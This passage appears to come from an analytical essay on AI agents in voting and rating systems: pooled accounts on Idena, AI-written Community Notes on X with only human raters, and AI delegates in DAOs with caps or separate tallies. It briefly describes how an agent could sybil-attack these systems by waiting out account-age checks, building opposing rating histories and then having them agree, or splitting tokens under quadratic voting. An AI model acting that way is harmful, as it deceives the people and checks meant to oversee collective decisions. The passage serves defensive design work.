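| Accounts in May 2022 | Share of accounts | Share of rewards | Share of votes |
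|---|---|---|---|
| Held individually | 27% | 18% | 89% |
| In pools of more than 15 | 61% | 70% | 2.4% |

A pool could have split up again and regained its votes after three tests. The researchers never saw this happen, probably because the operators cared more about the money. The same rule might not work in a network where operators valued votes more than rewards.

Some of the accused operators said they offered a service to willing participants, who were glad to avoid the technical work. Ohlhaver and colleagues accept that the payment records alone fit this explanation. They consider it unlikely for the large pools because they found no advertising for such services, no legal disputes and no complaints from participants, and because two of the largest operators admitted paying people to take the tests. This reasoning is plausible but indirect. Nikulin also founded Idena, and he and Berman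 hold its currency, so the study isn't independent.

Warnings inside the test software had little effect. In May 2022 Idena replaced equal shares with shares that rose with the amount of money each identity had locked up, though with diminishing returns. An Indonesian pool that had grown to over 1,400 accounts closed after later rule changes.

The Idena operators were people, but an AI agent could do most of their work, and the pattern of transfers suggests they had already automated some of it. A personhood check would still find a living human behind every account. Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that voting systems should account for who acts together, and give more weight to proposals that win support from people who usually disagree.

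### Human raters on X's Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, already counts agreement in roughly this way. Contributors write short notes on misleading posts, and other contributors rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note publicly only if contributors with different views rate it as helpful.

Li, De and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked on Community Notes at X, proposed in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* letting AI systems write notes while only humans rate them. They argued that people trust a note because of who evaluates it, so whether a human or an AI wrote it matters less. This is like letting an agent write change 812 as long as Ana and Ben review it.

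The rating system predicts how user *u* will rate note *n*:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

The first two terms account for how generous raters are in general and how generous this rater is. The product *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ captures support that depends on the rater's viewpoint, and *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness score. Suppose the first two terms are zero and the two sides have *f*ᵤ = 1 and *f*ᵤ = −1. A note that everyone rates 1 gets *i*ₙ = 1. If the first side rates a note 1 and the second rates it 0, the ratings fit a lower score, *i*ₙ = 0.5, with *f*ₙ = 0.5.

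Raters have responded well to AI-written notes since X opened Community Notes to AI writers. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think-tank study of the seven months to March 2026, counted 24 active AI accounts. These accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes but 13.9% of the notes that X displayed. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes, compared with 8.9% of the notes written by humans.

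In a three-month field test reported in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) compared 1,614 notes from their own AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. But X gives AI writers access to a post only after enough users have flagged it, so their notes often arrived later and collected fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18). Both researchers had also worked on the 2025 proposal.

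The flagging rule may also explain part of R Street's result, since AI writers work only on posts that many people already consider misleading. Columbia Journalism Review is more cautious about the quality of AI notes. It found them neither clearly better nor clearly worse than human notes, and it noted large differences between AI writers.

AI writers have since come to write a much larger share of notes. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight of them wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception. X has also tested a feature that lets human contributors request an AI-written note, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*. Raters are therefore the main human check on many of the notes X publishes.

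X's checks on raters are fairly weak. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, an X representative told Canada's Parliament that a contributor needs an account in good standing that is at least six months old and has a verified phone number. Twitter, as X was then called, announced similar conditions in 2022. An unofficial copy of its *Signing up* guide from that period reasonably describes the conditions as making contributors "more likely" to be real people. An agent could wait six months, and its operator could supply a phone number.

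X's interface for AI writers lets them find posts and submit notes, but not rate notes. This keeps honest AI writers out of the ratings, though an agent using an ordinary account could still rate notes as a person does. The 42,521 raters in Li and Bakker's study had passed X's checks, so their ratings show what accepted accounts liked. Most of those accounts probably belonged to people, but the study had no way to confirm this.

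Requiring agreement between opposing groups makes manipulation harder, but an agent with many accounts could build up opposing rating histories and later have the accounts agree. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found in a simulation that a coordinated minority of raters could keep helpful notes from appearing. A personhood credential would make it harder for one operator to assemble such a group.

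The growing number of AI notes also gives human raters more work. Most notes never get enough ratings for a verdict, and Li and colleagues warned in 2025 that AI writers could overwhelm the raters. They suggested giving raters AI assistance, for example by having one AI system criticise a note while another defends it. This could help people spot a persuasive but false note. But if raters simply follow the assistant's advice, their ratings will mostly reflect an AI system's judgement.

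### AI delegates in online organisations

X tries to keep AI out of the vote, but some decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which make decisions by voting on a blockchain, allow it in. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) describes the UOMI Network, where agents vote on members' behalf according to rules set in advance. *QOC DAO* (2025) presents a design that introduces AI in three stages. In the final stage, AI agents representing different groups make the decisions, and no human reviews the result.

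The main argument for AI delegates is that few people vote in DAOs. An agent can read every proposal and vote on a Sunday night or during a holiday, as *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) points out. Agents may also notice things that people miss, such as a proposal whose code differs from its description.

*DAO-AI* (2025) compared an AI agent's simulated votes with the actual results of DAO votes and found they matched about 93% of the time. This shows that the agent can predict results, but is weaker evidence that it votes well. If most proposals pass, an agent that always voted yes would also score highly. A delegate should also represent its own member, even when that member disagrees with the majority.

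*Slaying the Dragon* also warns that people who leave voting to agents may lose control of the organisation. An agent may miss changes outside the DAO, its owner may stop paying attention, and attackers may manipulate even an agent that shares its owner's aims. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) adds that influence may shift to whoever controls the most sophisticated agents.

Most DAOs weight votes by how many tokens a member owns, rather than giving each person one vote. *Toward Web 4.0* cites an analysis of over 370 proposals in two large DAOs, Compound and Uniswap, which found that three to five voters could decide most votes. In such a system, an agent gains nothing by spreading 100 tokens over 100 accounts. Under a quadratic rule, which counts the square root of each account's tokens, the same split would raise the agent's total from 10 votes to 100.

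### Counting people and agents separately

*Toward Web 4.0* sets out a condition that would limit the agents' influence without excluding them. AI agents may hold at most a fraction *τ* of all voting power. If people have *H* votes, the agents' votes can then count for at most:

*A* = *H* × *τ*/(1 − *τ*)

No current DAO enforces such a limit, according to the paper. An organisation could also publish two tallies, one for people and one for agents. Suppose each voter has one vote and the result is:

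| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| People | 300 | 340 |
| Agents | 260 | 60 |
| Combined | 560 | 400 |

The proposal passes, although most of the people voted against it. With a limit of *τ* = 20%, the 320 agents would count as 160 votes, and the proposal would still pass by 430 to 370. The people's majority would prevail only if the limit were below about 9%. Separate tallies for people and agents would show the disagreement whatever the limit is, and the organisation could make the people's tally binding and treat the agents' tally as advice.

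The strongest objection to separate tallies is that many agents vote on behalf of real members who have no time to vote themselves. If the organisation ignores the agents' tally, it ignores those members too, and a small group of people with more free time may decide for everyone. Separate tallies also give owners a reason to pass off their agents as human, so the organisation would have to put anyone without proof of personhood, even a human, in the agents' tally.

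For an ordinary decision about spending or maintenance, letting agents vote under a limit seems reasonable if members have chosen their agents' instructions. A decision that the rules reserve for people needs a binding human tally, even if turnout is low. In either case, a member and their agent should share one nullifier, so that only one of their votes counts. If Dana votes after her agent does, her ballot can replace her agent's.
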